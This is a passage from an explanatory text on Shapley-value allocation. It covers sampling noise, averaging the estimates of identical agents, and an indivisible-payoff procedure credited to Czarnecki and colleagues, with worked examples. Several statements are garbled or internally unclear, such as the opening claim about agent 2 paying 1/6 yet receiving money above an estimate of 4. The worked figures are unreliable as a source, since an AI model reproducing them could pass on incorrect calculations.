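Sampling noise matters if it can change who pays or who ranks higher. Agent 2 should pay 1/6, but it receives money if its estimate is above 4. This happens in about one run in four with 100 sampled orders and about one in fifty with 1,000.

To rank two agents, the error in each estimate must be smaller than half the gap between their Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* bases the number of samples needed to pick the top K players on the gap between the Kth and (K+1)th values. Agents 1 and 2 have equal Shapley values, so sampling more orders cannot rank them, and the report should list them as tied.

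Sampling error matters less when the valuations are uncertain. A Sapienza researcher with at most two publications has a Shapley value of at most 2, so a 5% sampling error is at most 0.1. Regrading one publication by one step, say from 0.7 to 1, can change its author's Shapley value by up to 0.3.

Identical agents should get the average of their estimates. Averaging introduces no bias because their true values are equal, and it keeps the total unchanged. It also ensures that two colleagues with the same claim get the same payment. For agents 1 and 2, averaging reduces the variance per order from 6.31 to 0.81. Matching that precision without averaging would take almost eight times as many orders. For the 100 agents who want the same good, the average is exactly 1 after a single order.

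The estimates for identical agents have to be compared before they are averaged, because averaging would hide any differences. The agents must also be provably interchangeable, for instance because they have the same goods, values and capacities, since similar estimates are not enough to establish this.

### Rewards that come in whole objects

Money can be divided to the cent, but seats, transplants and days of leave come in whole units. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *indivisible Shapley value* for dividing identical objects. Each player receives their Shapley value rounded up or down, and the payoffs add up to the number of objects.

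Symmetry can't survive this. If two players create one object together, only one of them can have it.

Rounding up the largest remainders can be unfair to groups. In an example by Czarnecki and colleagues, three players create two objects together and two others create one. The Shapley values are 2/3 for each of the first three and 1/2 for each of the other two, so this rounding gives all three objects to the first group.

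Their procedure avoids this by updating the game after each object:

1. Give every player its Shapley value rounded down and subtract these amounts from the worths. Players whose values are already whole numbers leave the game.
2. Go through the other players from the largest remainder to the smallest, and pick the first who still adds at least 1 to all the others.
3. Give that player one object and remove it from the game. A coalition of the remaining players is now worth either what it was worth before or what it was worth with that player minus 1, whichever is larger.
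4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no objects are left.

In the example, players 1 and 2 get one object each. Player 3 then adds nothing, because the objects its group created are gone, and the last object goes to player 4 or 5.

For convex games with whole-number worths, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the result lies in the core, and that no other whole-number division in the core that respects the rounding is closer to the Shapley value. For other games, they extend step 2 to players with a positive Shapley value in the updated game. The result still sums to the total and respects the rounding, but it may lie outside the core.

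Allocation games have decreasing marginals, so the core guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply to the dual game, which has increasing marginals and the same Shapley values. If all goods have whole-number values, one can run the procedure on the dual game. The result lies in that game's core, so no coalition gets more than its worth in the original game, which is Moulin's stand-alone test. In the four-agent example, the rounded-down values are 3, 3, 2 and 1, which leaves three units. These go to agents 1, 2 and 3, who each have a remainder of 5/6, so the result is 4, 4, 3 and 1.

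The procedure needs the worth of every coalition, so it works only for small groups. For large groups, Czarnecki and colleagues sample random orders of the players to estimate the Shapley values and how much the players in each pair contribute to each other's value. Their program repeatedly gives an object to the player with the highest remaining value. If that value is below 1, the program deducts the shortfall from the other players' values, mainly those of the players most closely connected to the recipient. This version is modeled on the exact procedure but does not guarantee an allocation in the core.

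They also give a fast method for distinct objects of equal value when a player can hold any number of them. In their example, five hunters have four sets of antlers, one from each of four hunts. The hunts were by hunters 1, 2 and 3; hunters 1, 2 and 5; hunters 3 and 4; and hunters 3, 4 and 5. The value of each set is split equally among the hunters who took part, so the Shapley values of hunters 1 to 5 are 2/3, 2/3, 7/6, 5/6 and 2/3. Hunters 3 and 4 get one set each, and two of the other three hunters get the remaining sets.

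A rule has to break this tie. If the program ranks the three hunters by sampled estimates, random noise determines who gets nothing. An open draw is fairer and easier to explain to the hunter who loses.
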